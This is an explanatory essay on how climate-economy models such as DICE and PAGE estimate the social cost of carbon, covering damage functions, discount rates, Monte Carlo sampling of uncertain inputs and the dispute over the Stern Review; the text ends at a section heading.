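# Uncertainty in climate-economy models and what it teaches the economics of AI catastrophe

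## How a climate-economy model prices a tonne of carbon

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a set of equations that links the economy, its greenhouse-gas emissions, the climate, and the economic damage from warming. Economists use IAMs to compare climate policies and to estimate the social cost of carbon (SCC), which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne. The United States and other governments have used SCC estimates to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost.

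DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is the IAM that researchers use most. The Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing it around 1990. In *An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases*, Nordhaus (1992) compared five policies and concluded that a modest carbon tax would slow warming efficiently, while rigid limits on emissions or on the climate would carry significant net costs. In *Pondering greenhouse policy*, the climate scientist whose simple climate model Nordhaus had built into DICE called the result a "giant methodological step forward". Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) published the current version, DICE-2023, in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*. Other economists continue to extend the model. For example, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added an AI sector in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. DICE has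 few enough equations that a reader can follow a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) through all of them.

### From output to welfare

DICE starts from the Ramsey model, a standard account of economic growth in which society consumes less today and invests in capital so that it can consume more later. Nordhaus added a second way to invest in the future, in which society pays to cut emissions now to avoid damage later. In each five-year step, an imaginary planner for the whole world chooses how much output to save and what share μ of emissions to cut.

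World output before any climate costs, Y, depends on productivity A, capital K and labor L:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Without climate policy, each unit of output brings with it σ tonnes of CO2, a ratio that falls at first by about 1.5 percent a year as technology changes. Land use adds some more. The planner's cuts apply to both, so that emissions are

E = (σY + E_land) × (1 − μ)

Part of this CO2 stays in the air, and oceans and plants take up the rest. Barrage and Nordhaus model this with four notional reservoirs that empty at different speeds, and more slowly as the natural sinks fill and the planet warms. Earlier versions of DICE lacked this saturation, which matters a good deal for large emissions. In a comparison of full carbon-cycle models, 30 percent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a 5,000-billion-tonne pulse.

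Each doubling of the CO₂ concentration traps an extra 3.93 watts per square meter, which in DICE-2023 leads to 3.0 °C of warming in the long run, a figure called the climate sensitivity. According to the working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), somewhat more than half of the warming arrives with a time constant of about four years and the rest with one of 236 years, so a tonne emitted today goes on doing harm for centuries.

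The damage function turns warming into economic loss. With T for warming in °C since 1765, the lost share of output is

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

which comes to 3.1 percent at 3 °C and 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus built the figure at 3 °C from three parts: 1.6 percent from a review of published estimates, 1 percent from a study of tipping points in the climate system, and 0.5 percent that they added on their own judgment, because the published studies mostly omit such things as biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest. They fitted the curve to estimates for warming of up to 4 °C and warn against using it above that.

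Cutting emissions also costs output, and the lost share is

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

Here θ is the cost of eliminating all emissions, which falls from about 11 percent of output in 2020 to 2.7 percent in 2100 as technology improves. Because of the exponent, each further cut costs more than the last. Halving emissions in 2020 would have cost 1.8 percent of output, a sixth as much as eliminating them.

What remains after damage, abatement and saving is consumption. The planner wants the path with the highest total welfare W, a sum over all periods t:

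W = Σ L(t) × [c(t)^(1−η) / (1−η)] × Π(t)

In this expression, c is consumption per person, L is population, and Π is a discount factor that shrinks with time. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. The 2016 version of DICE uses an η of 1.45, which means that an extra dollar does 37 percent as much good when it goes to someone twice as rich.

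### The SCC and the discount rate

The SCC is a ratio of two small changes in welfare:

SCC = −(∂W/∂E) / (∂W/∂C)

The ratio is the welfare lost from one more tonne of emissions divided by the welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption in the same year, so its units are dollars per tonne. The calculation can be thought of as comparing two runs of the model that differ by a single tonne. The extra tonne raises the temperature very slightly for a very long time, which lowers output a little in every later period, and the SCC is the discounted sum of those losses. Along the optimal path, the SCC also equals the carbon tax that the planner would choose, provided that no limit on the speed or size of emissions cuts constrains the planner, who keeps cutting until avoiding one more tonne costs as much as the damage that tonne would cause.

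Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the SCC for 2020 at $66 per tonne of CO2 under current policies, in 2019 dollars. Older papers often quote prices per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so the same estimate is about $242 per tonne of carbon. The SCC is lower on the optimal path, at $50 per tonne of CO2, because the planet is cooler there. Damages rise faster at higher temperatures, so a little extra warming does less harm on a cooler planet.

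Most of the damage lies decades or centuries ahead, so the answer depends heavily on how the modeler compares a dollar then with a dollar now. The Ramsey rule gives the discount rate r as

r = ρ + η × g

where ρ is the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The second term says that if people will be richer, a dollar lost then hurts less. Nordhaus (2016), in *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change*, set ρ at 1.5 percent and η at 1.45, values that he chose so that returns on capital in the model would match those in real markets. With his projected growth of 1.9 percent a year, the rule gives 4.3 percent. At that rate, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about a dollar and a half today. At 2 percent it is worth $14, and at 1 percent $37.

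Economic growth has two opposing effects on the social cost of carbon (SCC). In Nordhaus's runs, high productivity growth leads to higher emissions and 5.3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 3.3 °C under low growth. Yet the SCC is $27 per tonne of CO2 with high growth and $53 with low growth, because the Ramsey rule discounts future losses much more heavily when people in the future are richer.

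The table gives the SCC for 2020 as Barrage and Nordhaus calculate it. Every row except the first is calculated for the policy that is optimal under that row's assumptions.

| Assumption in DICE-2023 | SCC, 2019 dollars per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Current policies | 66 |
| Optimal policy | 50 |
| Damage about three times as large | 124 |
| Constant discount rate of 5% | 32 |
| Constant discount rate of 4% | 49 |
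| Constant discount rate of 3% | 87 |
| Constant discount rate of 2% | 176 |
| Constant discount rate of 1% | 485 |

Tripling the damage multiplies the optimal social cost of carbon (SCC) by two and a half, while lowering the discount rate from 5 to 1 percent multiplies it by fifteen.

### One best guess for each input

All these numbers come from a single-valued calibration, in which the modeler enters one best guess for each input and runs the model once. One advantage is that anyone can change a number and see what happens, and a batch of eleven scenarios over 500 years takes 12 seconds on a good desktop computer. Another is that the run produces a definite recommendation. In DICE-2023 the optimal policy cuts emissions by 39 percent in 2050 and 84 percent in 2100, holds warming in 2100 to 2.6 °C instead of 3.6 °C, and is worth about $120 trillion in present value. Barrage and Nordhaus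 argue that a small model shows the tradeoff between consumption now and consumption later more clearly than a detailed one.

The model's drawback is its unrealistic planner. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* describes the planner in the 2013 version as choosing savings and emission cuts with full knowledge of how the cost of mitigation will evolve and how much harm each degree of warming will do. With that knowledge, the planner has no reason to hedge and nothing to learn.

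DICE's own record shows how far off a best guess can be. In 1992 Nordhaus projected a CO2 concentration of 399 parts per million for 2015, and the actual figure was about 402. His economic projections did much worse. The 1992 model projected world output of $109 trillion in 2100, while the 2023 draft projects $774 trillion. Part of the difference comes from a change in how economists convert currencies, but Barrage and Nordhaus still call the history of output projections "a complete disaster." When they reran the 1992 model, it gave an SCC of $18 per tonne of CO2 in 2019 dollars, a little over a quarter of today's estimate.

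Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, sorts what can go wrong in such a model into several kinds, of which three apply directly to DICE:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns a number that has a fixed true value which nobody knows. Climate sensitivity is the standard case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, gives a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C.
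- Scenario uncertainty concerns the time paths that modelers feed in from outside, such as population, productivity and the carbon intensity of output. Researchers often work with a set of five storylines that run from sustainable development to growth on fossil fuels.
- Structural uncertainty concerns the equations themselves. When Barrage and Nordhaus replaced the carbon cycle of DICE, they changed the model's answer without changing anyone's view of a particular number.

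Uncertainty about a model's parameters can overlap with uncertainty about the form of its equations. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed adding a high power of temperature to the damage function, so that 6 °C of warming would destroy half of world output, compared with 12.5 percent under the DICE-2023 formula. Cai discusses this proposal among the disputed parameters, though it changes the shape of the damage curve. There is very little evidence on warming beyond 4 °C to help choose between the shapes.

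Parameter, scenario and structural uncertainty require different remedies. Random draws work for parameters. They work for scenarios only if someone is willing to assign probabilities to the storylines, and for structure only where there are rival equations to draw from. The usual substitute is to run several models side by side, but Nordhaus points out that identical models would show no disagreement, however large the actual uncertainty.

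### Why average inputs need not give the average output

Even a modeler who cares only about the average outcome cannot always find it by running the model on average inputs. Suppose that warming of 1, 3 or 5 °C is equally likely, so the average is 3 °C. If damage rises with the square of warming, the three possible damages are 1, 9 and 25 units. Their average is 11.7, but damage at 3 °C is only 9. With the DICE-2023 coefficient, the expected loss is 4.0 percent of output, while a run at 3 °C shows 3.1 percent. If damage rises with the cube of warming, the average damage is 51 units, while damage at 3 °C is 27.

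This is Jensen's inequality. When a curve bends upward, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average input. For the square of warming, the gap is the variance of warming, which is 2.7 here. Higher powers give more weight to the worst case, so the 5 °C outcome supplies 71 percent of expected damage under the square and 82 percent under the cube.

The SCC depends on the harm from a little extra warming, not on total damage. If damage rises with the square of warming, its slope rises in a straight line, and the gap between the average and the best-guess result disappears. At 1, 3 and 5 °C the slopes are 2, 6 and 10, which average 6, the slope at 3 °C. So if uncertainty about warming came only from uncertainty about future emissions, the best guess would do fairly well, at least for a fixed discount rate. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity brings the gap back, because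 a climate that warms more in total also warms more per tonne. The harm per tonne is the slope multiplied by the warming per tonne, and both rise in proportion to the sensitivity, so the harm per tonne rises with the square of the sensitivity.

### Monte Carlo runs and uncertainty in DICE

Monte Carlo analysis estimates the average by running the model thousands of times. The modeler gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, then draws a new value from each distribution for every run and records the result. Users of PAGE, a rival model, do this routinely. The results show how wide the range of plausible answers is, and their mean, median and mode can differ widely when the distribution is lopsided.

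Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023) did this for the climate alone in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*. They generated 1.5 million versions of a simple climate model, kept the 1,001 that fitted observed warming and the IPCC's ranges, and ran the 2016 version of DICE with each. With Nordhaus's discounting, their central SCC was $26 per tonne of CO2, and the 5–95 percent range was $15 to $44, so the top was about three times the bottom. With a lower discount rate, near 0.6 percent, the top was five times the bottom, probably because a lower rate gives more weight to the far future, where the 1,001 climates differ most.

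Nordhaus had studied uncertainty in DICE at length by 1994, in his book *Managing the Global Commons*, though critics sometimes write as if he had overlooked it. In the 2016 study he varied five inputs: climate sensitivity, productivity growth, the damage coefficient, the carbon cycle, and the rate at which the economy decarbonizes. He estimated that plain random sampling would take some 10 million runs, or about three months of computer time, so he divided each distribution into fifths, took one value from each fifth, and ran all 3,125 combinations. He did not vary the discounting parameters because he considered them expressions of preference rather than facts.

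Mean warming in 2100 was 4.22 °C, close to the best guess of 4.10 °C. The mean SCC was $34.5 per tonne of CO2, 15 percent above the best guess of $30.0. The gap is smaller than in the example with 1, 3 and 5 °C because Nordhaus's distribution for climate sensitivity is narrower. It has a mean of 3.13 °C and a standard deviation of 0.84 °C, so the mean of its square is only about 7 percent above the square of its mean. The rest of the gap presumably comes from growth, which affects the discount rate. The gap was smaller still on the optimal path, since the planner in each combination adapts policy to the damage that will occur there. Nordhaus acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because the planner learns the truth before acting. Economists have since built stochastic versions of DICE in which the planner has to act before the uncertainty is resolved.

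DICE-2023 still uses a single value for each input, but Barrage and Nordhaus now account for some uncertainty through the discount rate. They start with a riskless return of 2 percent a year and add half of a 5-point market risk premium, because they estimate that investments in cutting emissions share about half of the risk of the wider economy. The resulting rate is 4.5 percent in the near term and declines over time because of a precautionary adjustment for uncertain growth. They acknowledge that the evidence for the one-half estimate is limited and that a deterministic model cannot fully capture such uncertainties.

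*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports a probabilistic estimate from GIVE, a newer model in which growth, climate and damage are uncertain. The mean is $185 per tonne of CO2 in 2020 dollars, with a 5–95 percent range of $44 to $413, at a near-term discount rate of 2 percent. DICE-2023 gives $176 at a constant discount rate of 2 percent. The two models also use different damage functions, so their similar results are partly coincidence, but the gap between $66 and $185 seems to come far more from the discount rate than from the random draws.

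## The PAGE model and its Monte Carlo runs

PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) normally runs on random inputs, whereas Nordhaus added them to a model that normally runs on best guesses. Chris Hope, of Cambridge University's business school, developed PAGE with colleagues, starting with PAGE91 in 1991, followed by PAGE95, PAGE2002 and PAGE09. In *The Marginal Impact of CO2 from PAGE2002*, Hope (2006) argued that climate change is so uncertain in every respect that a single best guess "could be dangerously misleading", and that a range of possible outcomes should inform policy instead.

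### From warming to damage

In PAGE2002, the user supplies paths for population, output and emissions, and the model calculates the warming and the damage. It has no planner who chooses savings and emission cuts. Unlike in DICE, damage in one decade does not slow growth in the next.

The model divides the world into eight regions and calculates results for ten separate years between 2001 and 2200. These years are close together at first and 50 years apart by the end, because emission forecasts become less accurate with time. Each one represents the years around it, so the damage calculated for 2100 is used for every year from 2090 to 2125.

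PAGE includes three kinds of damage. Economic losses, such as lower farm output, appear in the national accounts. Non-economic losses include harm to health and wilderness. The third kind, which Hope calls a discontinuity, is a large, abrupt loss, such as the melting of the Greenland or West Antarctic ice sheet.

For the first two kinds, the share of output that a region loses in a given year is

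loss = w × m × (X / 2.5)^n × (1 − a)

Here w is the loss in the European Union (EU) from 2.5 °C of warming, and m is a multiplier that adjusts it for other regions. X is the warming beyond what the region can tolerate without harm, n sets how fast damage grows with warming, and a is the share of the damage that adaptation prevents.

An abrupt loss becomes possible only when global warming T passes a threshold T*. Above the threshold,

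expected loss = (T − T*) × p × d × m

where p is the chance that each further degree adds and d is the share of output that the EU would lose. PAGE2002 does not decide whether the ice sheet melts in a particular run. It charges every run the chance of the loss multiplied by its size.

### Three numbers for each input

Hope gives each uncertain input a triangular distribution, defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The probability rises in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value, then falls in another to the maximum. The mean is the average of the three numbers. Climate sensitivity in PAGE2002 has a minimum of 1.5 °C, a most likely value of 2.5 °C and a maximum of 5 °C, so its mean is 3 °C, half a degree above the most likely value.

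The table gives some important inputs in PAGE2002 and in PAGE09, which Hope (2011) introduced in *The Social Cost of CO2 from the PAGE09 Model*.

| Input (minimum, most likely, maximum) | PAGE2002 | PAGE09 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an abrupt loss, °C | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Chance added per further °C, % | 1, 10, 20 | 10, 20, 30 |
| EU output lost if it happens, % | 5, 10, 20 | 5, 15, 25 |
| Exponent n for economic and non-economic damage | 1, 1.3, 3 | 1.5, 2, 3 |

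According to Hope's 2006 paper, 31 uncertain inputs affect the cost of an extra tonne, while the whole model has about 80, depending on the regions and kinds of damage in use. The larger count includes the costs of adapting and of cutting emissions, which do not affect the cost of a tonne. Only 20 of the 31 inputs actually vary, because the appendix lists the same minimum, most likely value and maximum for the other eleven.

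### One draw, then thousands

A run begins by drawing one value for each input. The climate sensitivity sets how far each region would eventually warm, and the response time sets how quickly. With a response time of 50 years, a region goes through about a third of its remaining warming in 20 years.

Suppose that in one draw the world, and each region in it, has warmed by 5 °C in 2100. Suppose also that the draw has an exponent of 2, an economic loss of 0.6 percent and a non-economic loss of 1 percent in the EU at 2.5 °C, a threshold of 4 °C, a 15 percent chance per further degree, an abrupt loss of 16 percent, and a multiplier of 2.5 for India and South-East Asia. The formulas then give these losses for 2100, as percentages of output:

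| Kind of damage | EU | India and South-East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Non-economic | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Abrupt (expected value) | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 16.5 |

The EU's economic loss is tiny because PAGE2002 assumes that adaptation lets rich regions avoid all economic damage from the first 2 °C of warming and 90 percent of the damage beyond that. The model assumes that poor regions avoid half of their economic damage.

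The model multiplies these percentages by each region's output, does the same for the other years and regions, and discounts the total back to 2000. At the 2006 paper's discount rates of 3.8 to 4.7 percent, a dollar lost in 2100 counts for about 1.4 cents. The model then repeats the calculation with the same draw but 10 percent lower emissions in 2001, a cut of 800 million tonnes of carbon. The SCC for that draw is the difference in damage divided by 800 million.

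Repeating this for many draws gives a distribution of costs. Hope spread the draws evenly over each input's range, because purely random draws need more runs for the same precision. Averaged over the draws, the cut saved $15.5 billion, or $19 per tonne of carbon (about $5 per tonne of CO2). The 5–95 percent range was $4 to $51 per tonne of carbon.

PAGE95 had given a mean of $21 per tonne of carbon, in 1990 dollars. Hope warned that its agreement with the newer figure was misleading, because several changes had happened to cancel out. Among them, a larger estimate of the world economy in 2000 had raised the newer figure by 82 percent, and lower economic losses in poor countries had cut it by 55 percent.

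### From $81 to $106 per tonne of CO2

PAGE2002 became well known through the Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government that called for early and deep emission cuts. The review put the SCC at about $85 per tonne of CO2, or $312 per tonne of carbon, and described the calculation as preliminary. In *New Insights from the PAGE09 Model*, Hope (2011) repeated the calculation with 100,000 runs and got a mean of $81, with a chance error of about 25 cents. With 1,000 runs, the chance error would be about $2, so the mean could easily be off by a few dollars.

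PAGE09 gives a mean of $106 per tonne of CO2. Hope showed that the moderate rise from the earlier figure is the net result of large changes in both directions. The table shows the changes made one at a time.

| Change | Mean SCC, dollars per tonne of CO2 | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| PAGE2002 with the Stern Review's inputs | 81 | |
| Different scenario for population, output and emissions | 33 | ÷ 2.5 |
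| Tonne emitted in 2010, not 2001 | 40 | × 1.2 |
| Ranges for time preference and the elasticity of marginal utility | 15 | ÷ 2.7 |
| 2005 dollars, not 2000 dollars | 17 | × 1.1 |
| Valuation by an average EU resident, not a world-average person | 73 | × 4.3 |
| Other changes to the model | 56 | ÷ 1.3 |
| Less adaptation | 71 | × 1.3 |
| New climate response | 106 | × 1.5 |

The change of scenario matters mainly because of population. The Stern Review used the IPCC's A2 scenario, in which 14 billion people are alive in 2100, while PAGE09 uses A1B, which has 7 billion. When Hope changed only the emissions and kept A2's population and output, the mean fell only to $72.

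The discounting inputs also lower the figure. The Stern Review used a pure rate of time preference of 0.1 percent a year and an elasticity of marginal utility of 1. PAGE09 draws the rate from a triangular distribution between 0.1 and 2 percent and the elasticity from one between 0.5 and 2, so on average it discounts the future more heavily.

The largest factor, 4.3, comes from a change in whose dollars the result is expressed in, not from the climate. Both versions give more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person than to a dollar lost by a rich one, so the weighted total depends on whose dollars are used as the unit. PAGE2002 uses those of a person with the world's average income, about $8,000 a year, and PAGE09 uses those of an average EU resident, with $28,400. A dollar means less to the richer person, so it takes more of them to match the same harm. In the dollars of the world-average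 person, PAGE09's $106 would be about $24, less than a third of the Stern Review's figure. It would be $166 in a US resident's dollars and $10 in those of someone in India or South-East Asia.

The last two rows are closer to what most readers would expect from an update. PAGE09 assumes that adaptation is about half as effective as in the Stern Review's runs. It also replaces the triangular distribution for climate sensitivity with a calculation from two other inputs, the Earth's response time and the transient climate response, which is the warming after 70 years in which CO2 rises by 1 percent a year. Compared with the Stern Review's runs, the mean sensitivity rises from 2.8 °C to 3.0 °C, the highest values rise from 4.5 °C to nearly 7 °C, and the planet warms faster.

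"Other changes" covers several revisions that Hope could not undo separately. In one of them, PAGE09 draws a random number to determine whether an abrupt loss occurs in a run, whereas the earlier version deducted the expected loss from every run. As a result, most runs go a long time without the loss, and some include all of it.

### The mean and the most likely cost

That revision helps to explain why the results became so lopsided. All figures in the table are in dollars per tonne of CO2.

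| | PAGE2002, Stern Review inputs | PAGE09 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81 | 106 |
| Median | 62 | 51 |
| 5–95 percent range | 16 to 208 | 12 to 290 |
| Highest values, roughly | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The mean rose while the median fell. In PAGE09 the mean is twice the median, and about three-quarters of the runs give a cost below the mean. The mean of $106 is therefore a poor guide to a typical run, but it is the right figure for a government that wants to weigh each possible loss by its probability.

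The most likely, or modal, cost can mean two things. One is the cost that occurs most often among the runs. Hope gives means and medians but no modes, though his percentiles allow a rough estimate. PAGE09's runs are densest between $12 and $28, where a fifth of them fall, so the mode is probably in that band, at about a quarter of the mean or less. PAGE2002's runs are densest between about $22 and $37, less than half of their mean.

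The other meaning is the cost from a single run with every input at its most likely value, which is what a single-valued calibration would normally report. The closest published run sets every input at its mean, and Hope found that it gives about $50 per tonne of CO2. The most likely values would probably give a lower cost, because the transient climate response has the strongest influence on the SCC and its most likely value is 1.3 °C, below its mean of 1.7 °C. Using the most likely values for the discounting inputs would raise the cost slightly.

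### What sampling adds

Comparing the single run at mean inputs with the random runs also isolates the effect of sampling, because the model and the average of every input stay the same. The single run gives an SCC of about $50 per tonne of CO2, while Hope's 10,000 random runs gave an average of $102. Total damage up to 2200 doubles too, from about $200 trillion to $400 trillion. In Nordhaus's study of DICE, random inputs raised the SCC by only 15 percent over the best guess.

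Part of the difference comes from abrupt losses. A threshold is an extreme case of a curve that bends upward, and a run with a single value for the threshold can leave out the risk entirely. If the threshold in PAGE2002 is set to its most likely value, 5 °C, there is no chance of an abrupt loss at 4 °C of warming. But the threshold is below 4 °C in 22 percent of draws, and the expected abrupt loss at 4 °C, averaged over all draws, is 0.18 percent of EU output.

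In PAGE09 the effect is concentrated in fewer runs. Hope calculated the SCC by changing emissions by 100 billion tonnes of CO2 and dividing the resulting change in damage by that amount. In about 300 of the 10,000 runs, the extra emissions brought an abrupt loss forward, for example from 2100 to 2075, and some of these runs gave an SCC of up to about $5,000. In the later batch of 100,000 runs, the top 1 percent contributed $22 of the $106 mean SCC.

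Extreme runs are only part of the explanation, because the mean without that top 1 percent is still $84. The discount rate probably explains much of the rest. Nordhaus held the discounting parameters fixed, while PAGE09 draws them at random, and low values raise the SCC by more than high values reduce it. Hope extrapolated in a straight line from the middle of the ranges and got a mean of about $220 for the Stern Review's low values, but running the model with those values gave $291.

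Changing the input ranges can move the model's mean result far more than random sampling does. Hope (2008), in *Optimal carbon emissions and the social cost of carbon over time*, used PAGE2002 and got a mean social cost of carbon (SCC) of $14 per tonne of carbon, while the Stern Review got about $310. Both figures were averages over random draws from the same model. Hope attributed the whole gap to two choices. First, the Stern Review converted currencies by purchasing power instead of market exchange rates and expressed the result in 2000 dollars instead of 1995 dollars, which together multiplied the SCC by about 3. Second, it set the pure rate of time preference at 0.1 percent, where Hope had used a range of 1 to 3 percent, which multiplied the SCC by about 7.

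Sampling doubled the SCC in PAGE09, and two choices of input raised it about twentyfold in PAGE2002. The doubling depends on how wide the ranges are and how sharply damage rises near the threshold, so it can't be assumed for other models.

### Disputes over the input distributions

The ranges are based largely on judgment. Hope acknowledged this in 2006, especially for the minimum and maximum values of the regional multipliers, which he chose to cover the studies that the IPCC cited. He argued that leaving out a poorly understood risk is worse than including it with a wide range. That is a good reason to include abrupt losses, but it does not show what their range should be.

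Ackerman, Stanton and colleagues (2009) showed how much depends on that in *Did the Stern Review underestimate US and global climate damages?*. They first removed adaptation from PAGE2002, which brought mean damage in 2100 to 3.4 percent of world output. They then lowered the most likely threshold for an abrupt loss from 5 to 3 °C, raised the most likely chance of that loss per further degree from 10 to 20 percent, and raised the most likely damage exponent from 1.3 to 2.25. Mean damage rose to 6.4 percent of world output, and the part due to abrupt losses rose from 0.3 to 2.6 percent of output. The old ranges had some odd consequences, such as making 4 °C of warming only about two and a half times as bad as 2 °C when the exponent is 1.3. But as Ackerman and colleagues admitted, there is essentially no direct evidence on the exponent, so their own range is a judgment too.

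Hope was one of the four authors, and he answered the criticism by changing the model. PAGE09 has the same ranges for the threshold and the chance per degree as the 2009 paper, a higher exponent and less adaptation. Hope also encourages users to replace any default range with their own. Doing many runs reduces only sampling error. With 100,000 runs, the mean of PAGE2002 is accurate to within about 50 cents, but it still depends on the distributions the modeler chose.

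A second objection is that PAGE09 treats nearly all its inputs as independent, so a high draw for one doesn't make a high draw for another more likely. Hope states this assumption without arguing for it, and the inputs may well be linked. If economists have underestimated the harm to Africa, for example, they have probably underestimated the harm to Latin America for the same reasons. Independent draws let such errors cancel out across regions, which makes the range of world damage too narrow.

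The effect on the mean depends on which inputs move together. In PAGE2002 the expected abrupt loss is proportional to the chance per degree times the size of the loss. Even if these two always rose and fell together, the mean of their product would increase by at most a tenth. A link between climate sensitivity and the threshold could matter more, because both determine how soon an abrupt loss becomes possible.

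Triangular distributions also rule out any value beyond their endpoints. The one for climate sensitivity in PAGE2002 allows a 3 percent chance of a value above 4.5 °C and no chance of one above 5 °C, whereas the IPCC said in 2007 that 6 °C or more could not be ruled out. PAGE09 partly meets this objection, with a 5 percent chance of a sensitivity above 4.6 °C, but an abrupt loss in the model still never costs the EU more than 25 percent of its output. Dietz went further in *High impact, low probability*, which tests how far the economic case depends on unlikely disasters. It uses a probabilistic climate-economy model with fat-tailed distributions, in which probability falls very slowly as values become more extreme.

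## The Stern Review and the dispute over its numbers

PAGE also produced the Stern Review's most quoted result. Nicholas Stern, head of the British government's economic service and a former chief economist of the World Bank, concluded in 2006 that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as an immediate and permanent loss of 5 to 20 percent of consumption per person. He estimated that stabilizing greenhouse gases would cost about 1 percent of world output a year. Most earlier cost-benefit studies had recommended modest cuts, and other economists soon argued about how Stern's team had reached such a different answer.

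### From a thousand runs to one percentage

Hope's own studies averaged the money value of the damage across runs, whereas Stern's team averaged welfare. In *Some Economics of ‘Dangerous’ Climate Change*, Dietz, Hope and Patmore (2007) explain the method and rerun it with other assumptions.

The calculation starts from a world without climate change, in which consumption per person grows by 1.3 percent a year, from about $6,000 in 2001 to $79,000 in 2200. Each of 1,000 PAGE runs subtracts its own damage, which gives 1,000 paths of consumption. For each path, the team converted consumption into utility, discounted that utility at the pure rate of time preference ρ, and added it up over people and years. The average of the 1,000 totals is the expected utility.

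Unlike a calculation with one fixed discount rate, this method discounts runs with heavy damage and slow growth at a lower rate than other runs, because the Ramsey rule ties the rate to growth. A dollar lost in those runs also counts for more, because people in them are poorer.

Expected utility has no natural unit, so the team converted it into a balanced growth equivalent. This is the level of consumption today that would give the same expected utility if it grew at a steady rate forever. The cost of climate change is the percentage by which the balanced growth equivalent falls when the model includes damage. A cost of 5 percent therefore expresses losses that mostly occur after 2100 as a single percentage reduction in consumption. It doesn't mean that climate change had already made people 5 percent poorer in 2006.

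Stern's team set the elasticity of marginal utility, η, at 1, which makes utility the logarithm of consumption. For a constant population, the cost x then follows from

ln(1 − x) = average of ln(1 − d)

where d is the share of consumption lost in a given run and year, and each year t has a weight proportional to e^(−ρt). Growth has dropped out of the formula. A loss of 10 percent counts the same whether people have $6,000 or $79,000, so only the percentage losses and the weights matter.

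PAGE stops in 2200, and the team assumed that that year's percentage loss would continue forever. The years after 2200 carry 82 percent of the weight in the formula when ρ is 0.1 percent, but only 5 percent when ρ is 1.5 percent. The mean loss in the team's main scenario is 2.6 percent of world output in 2100 and 11.3 percent in 2200, so a result near 11 percent mostly reflects the loss in the model's final year.

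Stern's team chose 0.1 percent on ethical grounds. They saw only one good reason to give people's welfare less weight because they live later: humanity might die out first. The 0.1 percent is thus a hazard rate, and it implies an almost 10 percent chance that humanity will die out within the next hundred years.

### How 5 percent became 20

The Review's range comes from adding kinds of harm one at a time. The table shows the cost as a percentage of consumption, now and forever.

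| What the estimate includes | Main climate scenario | Warmer scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Market losses and the risk of an abrupt loss | 5 | 7 |
| The same, plus harm to health and the environment | 11 | 14 |
| The same, plus extra weight for losses in poor regions | | about 20 |

Counting direct harm to health and the environment roughly doubles the estimated cost. The warmer scenario includes natural feedbacks, in which warming weakens the land's uptake of carbon and releases methane from permafrost and wetlands. According to Dietz, Hope and Patmore, these feedbacks raise mean warming from 3.9 °C to 4.3 °C in 2100 and from 7.4 °C to 8.6 °C in 2200.

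The last step has a weaker basis than the others. The welfare calculation used a single average consumer for the whole world, so it could not give more weight to losses in poor regions. Stern's team judged that this weighting would raise the cost by a quarter or more and adjusted the total accordingly.

The range of 5 to 20 percent is not a confidence interval, because the Stern Review did not say how likely the warmer scenario was compared with the main one, and the low end leaves out effects on health and the environment. The spread across model runs is separate from this range. In the main scenario, the 5–95 percent range for the loss in 2200 is 2.9 to 29.4 percent of output.

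### The objection to the discount rate

Nordhaus responded before the end of 2006 with *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2006). He attributed the Review's call for sharp and immediate emissions cuts to its near-zero discount rate, and argued that the call would not be justified if the discount rate were in line with market returns. The published version, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2007), attributes the call to near-zero time preference "combined with a specific utility function". The utility function matters because time preference alone explains only part of the difference between his discount rate and Stern's.

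Stern's discount rate was 1.4 percent (0.1 + 1 × 1.3). *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes this as much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. Nordhaus's version of DICE at the time used a rate of about 5.5 percent (1.5 + 2 × 2). The table shows what $100 of damage a century from now is worth today under each rate, and under Stern's rate after swapping in one of Nordhaus's inputs at a time.

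| Inputs | Discount rate, % | Value today of $100 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4 | $25 |
| Stern, with time preference of 1.5% | 2.8 | $6.30 |
| Stern, with an elasticity of 2 | 2.7 | $7.00 |
| Stern, with growth of 2% | 2.1 | $12.50 |
| Nordhaus | 5.5 | $0.47 |

The same damage is worth 53 times as much at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. Differences in time preference account for 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the rates, and differences in the elasticity and growth account for the other 2.7. The Ramsey rule multiplies the elasticity by growth, so changing both has a larger effect than the sum of changing each alone.

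Stern's team rejected Nordhaus's practice of matching market returns because unborn people do not trade in today's markets. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) criticized the team for ignoring agent-relative ethics, an alternative to impartiality between generations. In this tradition, which goes back to David Hume, people may give more weight to those closer to them, so a positive rate of time preference between generations is defensible.

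### Dasgupta, Weitzman, and Tol and Yohe

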